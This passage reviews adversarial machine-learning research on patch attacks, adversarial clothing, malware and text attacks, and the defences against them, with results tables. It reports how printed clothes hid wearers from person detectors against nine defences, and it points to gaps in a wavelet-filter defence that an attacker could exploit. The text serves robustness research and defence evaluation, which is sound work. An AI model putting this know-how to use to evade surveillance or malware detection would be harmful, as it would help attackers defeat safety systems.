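Training against rectangles also helped against other shapes, and gave much better protection against the eyeglass frames. It helped less against larger patches. The training rectangles covered about 10 per cent of each face, and the network in the table still got 96.5 per cent right when a patch covered 15 per cent of the face, but only 63 per cent when it covered 20. The defence also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by about six points, or three with the faster version, which got 84 per cent of the stickered stop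 signs right.

Wu and colleagues simulated all the attacks on digital images. They argue that their results understate the protection against real stickers, which must also survive printing and changes of viewpoint. This argument is reasonable for stickers of the same shape and size, but it doesn't cover larger ones, which an attacker might use to offset those effects.

### Whether cheap, unrealistic examples are enough

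Rule-obeying examples can take a long time to generate, so training on ordinary ones would save time. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether this works on non-image tasks. For each task, they trained one model on quick-to-generate examples that break the rules and another on realistic examples, then attacked both models with realistic examples. The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

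| Task | Cheap examples | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on cheap | Trained on realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Swapped letters | Synonyms | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | Swapped letters | Synonyms | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | Swapped letters | Synonyms | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | Changes that keep the traffic features consistent | 0 | 100 | 100 |
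| Windows malware | PGD | Edits to working program files | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The botnet row is for one of three botnet datasets, and training on PGD examples also gave full protection on the other two. On malware, PGD examples were practically useless. They would have saved the most time there, since a realistic example took 45 seconds to make and a PGD example took 0.002 seconds. Examples that obeyed known rules about the malware features did no better than PGD examples. Those rules were necessary for a valid program but not sufficient.

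Training on more unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, did not help. On malware, increasing their number from 1,500 to 6,000 left the result unchanged. On text, training with them for four times as many epochs never matched five epochs with realistic examples.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by the direction of the perturbations. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Unrealistic and realistic perturbations had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware, where the realistic attack also moved inputs much further. Direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the similarity for text was about 0.9, as high as on two of the botnet datasets, yet the unrealistic examples gave only partial protection. The realistic text examples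 were more spread out, so the unrealistic ones may have missed many of them.

Wu and colleagues studied much the same question for images and found that norm-based examples helped a little in some tests and did harm in others. For layouts, the nearest evidence comes from plain curvature regularisation, which reduced attack success about four fifths as much as the rule-guided version did, even though its step corresponds to no legal layout. A defender with little computing time could reasonably try the unrealistic version first, provided the final test uses a realistic attack.

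### Defences against printed patches and clothes

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on real prints, using 30 kinds of patch and 540 phone pictures taken in different light, at 3 to 9 metres and from many angles. Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on the prints too. Those that succeeded included LGS, which suppresses areas with abrupt changes between pixels, and NAPGuard, which is trained to locate patches. One exception was PAD, which removed the patches but often mistook people for patches.

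LGS and NAPGuard both failed against a larger pattern. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning round in them. They designed one set of clothes against three versions of a person detector: one undefended, one adversarially trained, and one that limits unusually strong internal signals. The clothes hid the wearer in 83 per cent of frames when the detector used LGS and 96 per cent when it used NAPGuard, though neither defence had been used in the design. They hid the wearer in at least 65 per cent of frames against each of the nine defences tested.

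The adversarially trained detector shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its training used ordinary L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 rather than clothes.

| Clothes designed against | Undefended detector fooled | Adversarially trained detector fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 96.1% | 5.5% |
| Adversarially trained detector | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Three versions together | 96.1% | 64.8% |

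A test with only the first set of clothes would have made the defence look nearly perfect. Two wearers are a small sample, but the gap between 5.5 and 76.6 per cent is too large to attribute to sample size.

Some of the same researchers later combined adversarial training with a filter in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The filter uses a wavelet transform to measure how strongly brightness varies in each part of an image at several scales. At the finest scale, it compares the pixels in two-by-two blocks, giving a value of 1 for a block with one black column and one white column and 0 for a uniform block. The defence blurs any area where the smoothed value exceeds 0.17, with matching thresholds at coarser scales, and passes the image to an adversarially trained detector.

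The physical test used videos of clothes designed against an undefended detector. The combined defence scored an average precision of 100 on both kinds of clothing, but adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100. The test therefore could not show whether the filter adds anything.

The digital tests are more informative because the attacks targeted the defence itself. The table shows average precision against the strongest attack they tried.

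| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a flat board | 55.5 | 88.0 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 9.6 | 62.0 |
| Repeating pattern over all clothing | 29.1 | 70.1 |
| Camouflage-style clothing | 39.6 | 54.6 |

Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that a pattern whose wavelet signal is too weak for the filter to detect must also be a small perturbation, which the adversarial training covers. Their proof shows only the converse, that a small perturbation gives a weak wavelet signal. A large patch of uniform colour can differ greatly from what it covers and still give no signal except at its edges. The filter also works on a greyscale copy of the image, so it would miss a pattern of reds and greens of equal brightness. One of their attacks penalised the wavelet signal and could in principle have found such patterns. They ran it with only one penalty weight,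 and on the flat patch it lowered average precision only to 88.0. They did not print any pattern designed against the combined defence.
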